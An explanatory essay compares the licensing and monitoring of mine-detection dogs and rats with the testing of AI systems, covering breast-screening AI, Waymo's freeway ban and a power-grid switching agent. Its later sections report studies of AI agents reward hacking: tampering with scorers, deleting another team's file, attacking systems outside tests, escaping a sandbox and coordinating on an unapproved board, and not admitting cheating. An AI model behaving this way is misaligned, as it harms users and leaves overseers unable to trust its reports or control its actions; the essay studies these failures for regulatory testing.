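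Breast screening has a long-established version of the two-dog rule. In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram because one reader misses too many cancers. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace some of this double reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

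In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. For most women, then, software replaced the second reader, and the radiologist could see its assessment. Human readers are not always blind to each other's assessments either. At Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. This carries the same risk as letting one dog follow another.

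The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers are the nearest equivalent to mines found in cleared land.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
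| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group's interval cancer rate could be up to 20 percent higher and still count as no worse. The measured rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore showed that this use of AI was not much worse than double reading, but did not show that it prevented interval cancers.

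The improvement in the share of cancers found is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and that their reading workload fell by 44 percent. So screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer were found afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have gone unnoticed until a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The position paper suggests a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women and may provide more evidence.

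MASAI is a good model for a licensing trial because it tested the whole arrangement of software, radiologists and rules for sharing the work, then waited to see which cancers it had missed. But the result applies only to the version of the software in the trial, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with the newer 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45 percent. The update made the software better at finding cancers that radiologists already found, which is the least useful improvement in a second reader.

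Some interval cancers don't show on the earlier mammogram, so no reader could have found them there. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists review the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and separate the tumours that readers had overlooked from those that had left only minimal signs or none. Finding a tumour that leaves no sign on the image takes a different method, as does finding a mine that leaves no scent at the surface.

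Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is one such method. Gudmundsson (2026) explains in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that MRI finds more tumours than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone. Researchers at Karolinska therefore used AI to select women with normal mammograms but a high risk of a missed cancer, and offered some of them MRI. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that failures to detect cancer early were less than a fifth as common among the women who had the extra scan. A demining organisation could likewise send its metal detectors first to the ground where its dogs are most likely to have missed something.

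## Monitoring, renewing and withdrawing the licence

Dogs' results in the trial near Kabul changed so much within a year that a test result can go out of date before a 12-month licence expires. Between tests, the authority must check whether each animal still works well enough and take those that don't out of work.

### Daily, weekly and yearly checks

South Sudan's National Mine Action Authority requires these checks on every dog team:

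| When | Check | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Each working day | Health check, then a short test of obedience, motivation, concentration and detection | Demining organisation |
| Each week | At least one supervised training session | The organisation's dog trainer |
| Every two months, after a block of leave, and after more than two weeks without deployment | Refresher training and an internal assessment | Demining organisation |
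| Every three months | Outside assessment, at the work site or the accreditation field | National authority or the UN |
| Every six months | Veterinary examination, with the authority's dog officer present | An international vet |
| After 12 months | The accreditation expires | National authority |

The team runs the daily test at the work site before the search begins, on ground prepared with munitions like those the dog will look for. The handler or team leader records the result in the dog's logbook, which inspectors can ask to see at any time.

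The morning test is the smallest of the tests, but it catches a sudden decline soonest. Suppose it uses one target a day, and the share of mines a dog finds drops from 98 percent to 70 percent. On average, the dog will miss a target within three or four working days. The outside assessment could be almost three months away, and if it used three targets, the dog would have a 34 percent chance of finding all three and passing.

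A daily test will also sometimes cast suspicion on a good dog. A dog that still finds 98 percent of mines will miss about five morning targets in a year of 250 working days. Resting it for the day after each miss would take up 2 percent of its working time, which seems acceptable. Revoking its licence after one miss would be far too strict, because a dog that good would have less than a 1 percent chance of keeping its licence for the whole year.

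Over a year, the logbook can provide much better evidence than the licensing test. If the dog finds 245 of 250 morning targets, the 95 percent interval for its detection rate runs from about 95 to 99 percent. But the figure means little if the handler knows where the target is, or if the dog found it in the same place yesterday. To rely on the logbook, an authority would have to make the organisation move the targets and keep their positions from the handler.

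Because the licence expires every year, the organisation has to produce evidence that the dog can still do the job. Without an expiry date, the dog could keep working until the authority found a reason to stop it.

Some checks are triggered by events instead of a schedule. IMAS 09.41 calls for a retest after heavy rain. The retest is useful only if the targets got the same rain as the minefield. A test site 200 kilometres away may have stayed dry, which is a good reason for South Sudan's advice to set up evaluation areas as close to the work as possible. Under the South Sudanese standards, a dog may also need retraining after a sudden change in weather or terrain.

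IMAS 09.41 also calls for withdrawing an animal that gives faulty indications. In South Sudan, a handler who withdraws a dog must record the reason and the correction in the logbook. Faulty indications are a convenient warning sign because the deminer who digs learns about each one the same day. But an experiment with APOPO's rats showed that an animal can lose its ability to find mines without giving more false alarms.

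### Why skill fades without rewards

In a field with one mine per hectare, a dog that searches 2,000 square metres a day comes across a mine about once a working week. It usually gets no reward when it does, because nobody yet knows whether the indication is right. Without rewards, the trained response declines, which psychologists call extinction.

*Evaluating Landmine-detection Rats in Operational Conditions* (Mahoney, Edwards and colleagues, 2014) summarises an earlier experiment that measured how quickly rats' accuracy falls when they stop getting food for finding mines. Each day, five rats searched a box of 100 square metres containing one mine, and a rat that scratched within a metre of the mine got food. The rats found 97.8 percent of the mines on average. When the researchers stopped giving food, accuracy fell substantially, with the decline evident within three days on average. False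 alarms did not rise significantly. After the researchers started giving food again, accuracy took an average of four days to recover.

A yearly or even monthly test would be of little use against a decline this fast. It might also measure the rats at their best, since they would probably have had plenty of rewarded practice just before it. The four days of recovery also affect planning, because a rat that fails a check can't go back to work the next morning. APOPO rotates groups of rats between the minefield and a nearby training site, so that clearance continues while some practise.

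Mahoney and colleagues then tested how well rewarded practice prevents the decline. Each rat searched one box without rewards and, within an hour, a second box with rewards. When the boxes looked alike, four of the five rats showed no decline, and the fifth began to miss mines only after 48 days. A little rewarded practice every day seems to maintain the skill for weeks.

Next, the researchers hoed the unrewarded boxes to look like a minefield. The performance of three of the four remaining rats declined, after 18, 21 and 26 test days. The researchers brought the rewards back when a rat had found fewer than a third of the mines on the hoed ground for three days in a row without a similar drop on the ordinary ground. Two rats then recovered within a day or two, and the third needed ten days. The fourth rat kept up its performance for 40 days, finding 87 percent of mines on the hoed ground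 and 96.2 percent on the ordinary ground.

The experiment was small, but it shows a serious weakness in daily checks. Testing these rats only on ordinary ground would have suggested that they were in excellent condition, even though most of them were missing mines on ground that looked like a minefield. A daily check has to take place on ground the animal cannot easily tell from its workplace. South Sudan requires training sites to correspond to operational ones, but nobody can safely till a field containing buried test mines.

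It is less clear how much of this applies to dogs, because they may work partly for praise and play. If dogs lost their skill as quickly as the rats did, one training session a week would not be enough. The daily test could serve as the extra training if someone can tell the handler at once when to reward the dog.

Mahoney and colleagues suggest rewarding rats in the minefield itself. Other research had found that rats could detect a spot where a plastic bag of TNT had lain for 16 hours, even several days after the bag was removed. A demining team could leave scent at recorded places in this way and reward a rat for scratching there. The rat could not tell practice from work by the look of the ground. However, it might learn to find fresh TNT on the surface and do less well with mines buried for decades, so the team would still need some tests on real mines.

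### Planted images in airport screening

Airport security staff have a similar problem, because almost no passenger carries a bomb and people tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. Many airports use a system called threat image projection to keep screeners alert. Software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener has to report it like any other threat. The software then displays a message that the threat was not real. If the screener lets the bag through, the software alerts them to the miss and records it.

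The screener gets immediate feedback during ordinary work, which a mine dog does not. Supervisors get a miss rate from normal shifts instead of a special test. If a screener reports 90 of 100 planted threats, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 82 to 95 percent. The method has the same weaknesses as other tests with planted targets, since screeners may come to recognise the stored pictures or notice that an added gun looks slightly out of place in the bag.

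A hospital could do the same with doctors who use software to find tumours. It could add old scans with confirmed diagnoses to the day's work, and remove the results before they reached anybody's medical record. This would test the doctor and the software together. Including some tumours that the software is known to miss could also reveal whether a doctor had started to accept whatever the software reported.

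Planted images are less informative about the software alone. An animal can get bored or forget its training, but a fixed version of an image model, run with the same settings, will normally give the same answer to the same picture every day. Showing it an old picture again therefore provides no new evidence about its miss rate, but it is a very good way to find out whether somebody has changed the software or its settings. A survey organisation could run 50 reference photographs through its mine-detection software each morning and compare the marks with those from the acceptance test. A difference might mean that the supplier had replaced the model on its servers, or that a colleague had raised the confidence threshold.

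The reference photographs would not reveal a change in the surroundings. If the grass has grown since the acceptance test, the software will still mark all the mines in the old photographs but may miss half of those in new ones. To check, the organisation would have to lay inert munitions at recorded places near the area it is surveying and photograph them on an ordinary flight. For software that works from photographs, this is the closest equivalent to a retest after heavy rain.

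### When an animal misses a mine

A second dog or an inspector may find a missed mine, or somebody may step on it. Under the South Sudanese standards, a munition found in land under inspection is a critical nonconformity, the term for a square metre that fails the clearance requirements. An organisation that departs from its own procedures or from the national or international standards has its accreditation suspended. But a dog can miss a mine even when everybody follows the rules, so it makes sense to take the dog off work as a precaution until someone knows why.

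The organisation then has to decide how much land to search again. If the last good evidence about the dog is three months old, the dog may have searched 12 hectares since then, working 60 days at 2,000 square metres a day. Daily checks can reduce this area considerably. If the dog found its target on each of the ten mornings before the miss, a general loss of ability is unlikely, because a dog that finds only 70 percent of targets would do that about 3 percent of the time. The investigators should then look first at the ground, the weather and the handler. The logbook has to record where the dog worked each day so that the organisation can tell which land is in doubt.

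South Sudan calls for a root cause analysis after a failed test, and an inquiry into a missed mine needs one too. The cause determines which other land and animals are under suspicion:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | What else is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The animal | Recent misses in daily checks, or signs of illness | Land this animal has searched since its last good results |
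| The handler | Gaps in the search, or misses by the handler's other dog | Land searched by both of the handler's dogs |
| Training | Other dogs from the same programme miss the same munition | Every dog with that training |
| Supervision | Skipped checks, or a search in excessive wind | The whole site |
| Conditions | Other dogs also miss targets in the same weather or soil | All land searched in those conditions |

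If the mine is still intact, investigators can learn more by having other dogs search the same ground, but an explosion destroys this evidence. If all the dogs miss the mine, the scent is probably too weak. If they all find it, the first dog or its handler is a more likely cause of the miss. The handlers must not know where the mine is, and even then the comparison is imperfect, because whoever found the mine has left scent and disturbed the soil around it.

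Inquiries also have to look for patterns across accidents. In one documented case, teams on the road from Kabul to Kandahar missed TC-6 mines, which leave very little TNT in the soil above them. Retraining individual handlers would probably have done little about this, though the reports, read one at a time, could have looked like lapses by different teams. A national authority is better placed than any single organisation to notice such a pattern because it can collect reports from all of them.

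The South Sudanese standards tell anyone who has cause to believe that an activity will fail or do harm to report it to the authority or the UN. A handler may be unwilling to report a doubtful dog, though, because doing so could mean losing weeks of work. The organisation should therefore not cut the handler's pay while it investigates.

Repeating a search can be much easier with image software than with a dog team. If a survey organisation discovers that its model overlooks one type of mine, it can run all its old photographs through a corrected version, perhaps overnight. To do this, it must have kept the photographs and a record of which version examined them. Even a better model will not find a mine that long grass hid from the camera.

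### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a plan for post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is ten days if someone has died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

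The provider has to investigate the cause of an incident, but must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings before telling the authorities. This rule is sensible for software because a developer's first instinct is to correct the fault, and if the correction overwrites the old version, nobody else can establish what went wrong.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses it lists, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for these systems by up to 16 months for the listed uses and up to 12 months for the products.

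The definition of a serious incident is fairly narrow. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights, so it usually excludes failures that hurt nobody. Under a similar rule, a demining organisation would have to report a missed mine that injured someone, but not five missed mines that an inspector found before anyone was hurt. An AI provider's monitoring plan should detect harmless failures too, but the provider designs and runs that plan. A licensing authority would do better to require reports of every confirmed miss, as long as it does not punish organisations merely for reporting many.

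Approvals under the Act can also last much longer than approvals for dogs. When an outside body certifies a high-risk system, the certificate is valid for up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. That seems long for software whose operating conditions can change within months, unless the monitoring is very good.

### When an update needs a new test

A dog's ability can change without anyone intending it, whereas a model changes only when somebody replaces or adjusts it. The authority can therefore tie a licence to one version and require notice of any change. But a developer may release a new version every few weeks, and a full test each time would delay useful corrections or discourage the developer from making them.

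The US Food and Drug Administration deals with this through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit, along with the device, a plan that lists the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed method. A change outside the plan may need one.

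This works best for changes the manufacturer can describe precisely, such as supporting another model of scanner. A plan to "improve detection" would be too vague because it would allow almost any change. The plan also has to measure the right result. The update to the software from the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, would have counted as an improvement under a plan that ignored interval cancers.

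For mine-detection software, the amount of testing could depend on the change:

| Change | Reasonable test |
|---|---|
| New layout of the screen, with identical marks on the reference photographs | None |
| New confidence threshold | Count misses and false alarms again on stored test photographs |
| New camera or greater flying height | Repeat the acceptance test in the field |
| Retrained or replaced model | Test on all types of known munition, then repeat the acceptance test |
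| New munition or kind of ground | Add new targets to the test and widen the licence if the software passes |

Comparing total scores after retraining is not enough, because two versions of the software can have the same total but miss different munitions. Suppose both versions find 950 of 1,000 known munitions, and the new one finds 30 that the old one missed. It must then also miss 30 that the old one found. If those newly missed munitions are all the same type of small plastic mine, the update has made the software more dangerous wherever that mine is common.

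The authority should therefore compare the versions target by target. If the new version finds all of 299 munitions that the old one found, the authority can be 95 percent confident that the new version misses less than 1 percent of the munitions the old one finds. The developer could run this comparison under an approved plan. But it would soon learn which munitions were in the test, so the authority should withhold some targets and run its own comparison from time to time.

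### California's freeway ban on Waymo

In November 2026, California narrowed the licence of an AI system already in wide use, Waymo's driverless taxis, because the cars sometimes drove into parts of freeways that road crews had closed. Waymo runs the taxis in 15 metropolitan areas, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles issues its permits in that state.

Waymo had already tried to correct this once. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 and resumed them later in the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars had entered highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Rivers counts eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls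 On The Same Day*, 2026).

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California's DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard" to the public and barred them on 11 November. The order covers both Waymo's permit to carry passengers and its permit for driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

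The cars could still operate on city streets. Withdrawing the whole licence would have removed a service that, on the available evidence, makes those streets safer. A demining authority might likewise restrict a dog to dry soil if it still did well there but had become unreliable in wet soil.

That evidence is strong. Waymo has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, Waymo gives a reduction of 95 percent, or 55 fewer, which implies about three instead of 58.

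The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result in an outside study comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes per mile that people would normally report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), injury crashes were 81 percent lower. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 35 percent in San Francisco to 76 percent in Phoenix, except in Austin, where the rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, on a small sample.

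Neither set of figures shows that the ban was a mistake. Both are averages over all kinds of driving, and a car can be much safer than a person on average but still handle closed lanes badly. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page also describes its human benchmarks as crash rates on surface streets, which don't include freeways. If the benchmarks still exclude freeways, the comparison provides little evidence about safety there.

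Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, but this too is weaker reassurance than it sounds. If the incidents were independent, the formula for the upper bound on a miss rate also applies here, and 11 entries into closed lanes without an injury give a 95 percent upper bound of 24 percent on the chance of an injury per entry. The true risk is probably much lower, but the DMV did not have to find out by waiting for a car to hit a road worker. Waymo might not have had to report these 11 incidents under a rule like the AI Act's, which defines a serious incident by the harm it causes.

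However, to calculate a miss rate from the count of 11, the DMV would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly. It would also help to know how often human drivers enter closed lanes, for comparison.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV found the hazard remained despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on freeways, and it has set no date for their return. South Sudan similarly expects evidence of a correction before it retests a dog team.

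The DMV has not said what would count as proof. By the arithmetic for mine dogs, Waymo would need to handle 299 closures without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 100. The closures would have to differ in layout, lighting and traffic, because repeating the same closure 299 times would prove little. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it could collect this evidence without sending an empty car towards a road crew. One error in 100 might be too many for a fleet that encounters thousands of closures, in which case Waymo would need to test more of them.

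Waymo filed two more recalls at the end of November, one for the closed lanes and one because cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers reports that both seem to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and that one still had no fix. If one dog is at fault, an authority can suspend it and let the others work. But every Waymo car with the same software is likely to have the same fault, so there was no safe part of the fleet to leave on the freeways. Identical software did have the advantage of letting the company take every car off the freeways at once.

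The California order applied only in that state, although the cars in Phoenix, Miami and Austin were just as likely to drive into a closed lane. Waymo voluntarily suspended driverless freeway rides in those three cities. If it had not, the authorities in Arizona, Florida and Texas would each have had to decide whether they could act on evidence from California.

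## AI agents whose work is more than detection

A licensed mine dog searches for a short list of targets and signals with one trained response, such as sitting. A deminer then decides what to do about each indication. If the dog signals in the wrong place, someone digs unnecessarily. South Sudan's test has only one rule about damage the dog itself might do, which is that a dog fails if it scratches at the ground above a target. An AI agent plans a series of steps and carries them out with software tools or machinery, so its actions can hurt people, as can its failure to detect something.

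### Flagging a fault and switching the power

The difference is easiest to see where the two kinds of system work side by side, as in this invented example. A local power line, or feeder, serves 2,000 homes, 500 in each of four sections, A to D. Power enters at A through a circuit breaker, and a switch separates each section from the next. At the far end of D, an open switch called a tie leads to a neighbouring feeder with another 2,000 homes. A tree falls on section B, the breaker trips, and all four sections lose power.

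A model that only flags faults reads the sensors and reports the faulty section to an engineer. An examiner can test it by replaying sensor recordings from past faults and from days without faults, because the model's answers don't change the recordings. The examiner counts misses, false alarms and faults placed in the wrong section, and the arithmetic used to certify dogs applies unchanged.

An agent that also operates the switches has to cut off B and restore power where it can. Sections C and D each draw three megawatts, but the neighbouring feeder has only four megawatts of spare capacity, so it can supply only one of them. The agent should open the switches on both sides of B and the one between C and D, then close the breaker to restore A and the tie to restore D. That leaves 1,000 homes without power until the repair is made.

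A careless agent leaves C and D connected and closes the tie. After one minute, only 500 homes are without power, which looks like a better result. Ten minutes later, the overloaded neighbouring feeder also trips, and 3,500 homes are without power. An examiner who counted homes restored after one minute would have licensed the careless agent.

| What the examiner counts | Model that flags faults | Agent that also switches |
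|---|---|---|
| Missed or misplaced faults | Yes | Yes |
| False alarms | Yes; each wastes an engineer's time | Yes; each may cut off homes that had power |
| Dangerous steps, even if the result is good | Not applicable | Yes, including safe steps in an unsafe order |
| Delayed damage | Not applicable | Yes, so the test continues after the task looks finished |
| Actions outside the agent's permission | Not applicable | Yes, from a log the agent cannot edit |
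| False reports of what it did | Not applicable | Yes, by comparing its report with the log |

Recordings are no longer enough for the second test, because each of the agent's actions changes what happens next. The examiner needs a simulator, but cannot try every case in it. A network with 30 switches has more than a billion possible settings, even without counting the different orders in which the steps could be taken.

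Dangerous actions also have to be much rarer than misses. Closing a switch onto a line that a repair crew is handling could kill someone at once. If the agent makes ten switching operations a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the utility can expect a dangerous one about every 100 days. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 operations without a dangerous one. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A simulator could run that many, but only in situations its designers thought of. If they never simulated a crew working on a line that the records listed as empty, the test would provide no evidence about that case.

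The second test gets harder as the number of things the agent can do grows, but acting alone doesn't make it hard. Protective relays have opened circuit breakers automatically for about a century, and engineers can test a relay thoroughly because it has one action and a fixed rule for taking it. The obvious response is to limit what the agent can do. The licence could name the switches it may operate, and a simple interlock outside its control could block it from energising any line that a crew has locked out. Or the agent could only propose each step for an engineer to approve. That would make the licence similar to a dog's again, as long as the engineer has time to check the proposals properly.

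### Right results by improper means

In the example, the careless agent overloaded the neighbouring line by mistake. Agents also take improper shortcuts to a result that the examiner will accept. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. NIST, the US standards agency, links it to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for results. The model learns an unintended solution if that solution earns the reward. Clever Hans, the horse, learned in much the same way, but he could use only the cues that people happened to give him, while an agent with tools can search for the answers.

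The AI security firm Gray Swan launched the widest comparison of current models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and that Gray Swan runs every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. An examiner who measured only the free space would have passed the agent, even though it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

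| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

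The order near the top is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, two models from the same company, are almost 55 points apart, so it is hard to predict how a model behaves from who developed it.

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show which scenarios a model cheats in, and a licensing authority needs to know that. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, but it might be safe to license for most work and unfit for one kind. The scenarios also presumably all offer a way to cheat, so the rates don't directly predict how often an agent will cheat at work, where the opportunity may be rarer or the pressure greater.

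Older models showed the same behaviour in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes exercises in which models had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, within set rules. All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the exercise, including the one they were running on. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

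Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated doesn't help much. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. AISI used another AI model to read the transcripts, and treats its counts of cheating as minimums because that model may have missed some cases.

An examiner who tests dogs avoids this problem by burying the mines, and testers of AI agents can similarly plant opportunities to cheat. Efroni built shortcuts into a well-known set of programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one, and nobody has to judge from a transcript whether the agent cheated. As with buried mines, the test measures only the response to what someone planted. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses more natural temptations, such as the chance to skip a verification step or to infer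 the answer from data near the task. At least one of the 13 models tested never gave in to them, so an authority could reasonably set a strict limit on cheating without ruling out every applicant.

An agent's record when working alone may not predict how it behaves in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheating accepted, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

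The instructions almost encouraged cheating, so the 33 percent is probably high for ordinary work. The comparisons are more useful. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw it went on to cheat, which is bad news for supervisors. The habit also carried over to a new problem with no shared record. There, 70 percent of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record. A dog may follow the trail of the dog before it, but it does not learn a new way to pass the test from it. An authority that licensed agents one at a time would therefore know little about how 50 of them would work together, and would have to test the group.

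A real case followed this pattern in July 2026. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents in a hacking test escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

There is less evidence about agents in everyday use. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports, of which 17.2 percent involve destructive actions and 3.4 percent severe harm. Like reports of missed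 mines, these show what can happen but can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

### Who answers for an animal, and who for a machine

When an AI agent cheats or causes damage, somebody has to answer for it. Writers on robot ethics have argued for years about whether the law on animals is a good model for deciding who. The answer affects whether a licensing authority should mainly examine the user or the developer.

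Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known defender of the comparison. In *The New Breed* (2021), Darling argues that people reason poorly about robots because they compare them with humans. She considers animals a better starting point, because people have long used them as autonomous and sometimes unpredictable helpers, and have long had laws about the harm they cause. She does not claim that robots and animals are the same, and writes that robots suffer no more than a kitchen blender does.

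The book's practical proposals, as listed by Grommé, Odendaal and ten Berge (2023) in a review also titled *The New Breed*, include licences for owners or operators, mandatory training and disclosure of risks. A demining authority would find these familiar. They make people responsible, whereas holding the robot itself accountable would resemble the medieval trials of pigs.

An earlier, narrower proposal by Schaerer and colleagues (2009) would make the owner of a semi-autonomous machine liable for supervising it negligently, as the law does with the owner of a domestic animal. In the power example, the utility would be responsible if it let the agent operate switches without ever having tested the agent on them.

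Johnson and Verdicchio's *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018) rejects the comparison. They agree that someone should be liable for what a robot does, but point out that people create all of a robot and only train an animal. They would treat the robot as a manufactured product with some unpredictability, and look first to the manufacturer for liability. They also argue that engineers know a robot's circuits completely and that human coders wrote its instructions.

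The philosopher John Danaher disputes that last point in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), arguing that large teams build robots using other people's parts, and that some of the software is opaque to everyone. He is right about modern AI agents, since nobody wrote the billions of numbers that determine what they do. Danaher also observes that we could control animals much more tightly, for example with electrodes in their brains, but refrain because it would be cruel. How much control we expect of an owner therefore depends partly on what we think we owe the animal.

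But Johnson and Verdicchio's main argument does not depend on complete knowledge. A developer chooses the training data and the rewards, decides when to release the model, and can correct every copy, which is far more control than a breeder has over a dog's nose. If an agent cheats because its training rewarded cheating, training the user would achieve little. The two sides are more compatible than they suggest. The animal comparison is a good reason to license and inspect the organisation that uses the agent, and the product comparison is a good reason to place separate duties on the developer. Their dispute also does not affect the method of testing, since an examiner can count a black box's failures whether or not it is alive.

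### Approval before release

Some proposals would place those duties on developers before a model reaches any user. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called for safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting to the government, and enforcement, possibly through licences to deploy a model. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that a released model is hard to recall. Developers would assess the risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, and keep monitoring it after release.

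Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that the approval of medicines, the usual precedent for licensing AI, transfers easily. A drug is a definite product with a stated use, whereas it is hard to say where a general model ends and the products built on it begin. Regulators also don't know in advance which harms to measure, which is a serious problem for a licence like the one used in demining, because the examiner has to choose the test items. For an agent that both writes software and books travel, the examiner has no equivalent of a list of local munitions.

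One response is to ask the developer for an argument instead of a score. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have to produce them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that an AI developer could use. Applied to the switching agent, they would be:

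- **Inability:** the agent has no connection to any equipment except four named switches.
- **Control:** if it gives a dangerous command, the interlock will stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause harm, but evidence about its behaviour shows that it won't.
- **Deference:** a more capable AI system that people have reason to trust judges it to be safe.

The first two are much easier to check than the others. An engineer can trace the wiring and try the interlock. Evidence of trustworthiness is weaker when a model may recognise a test, and a second AI system may share the first one's mistakes.

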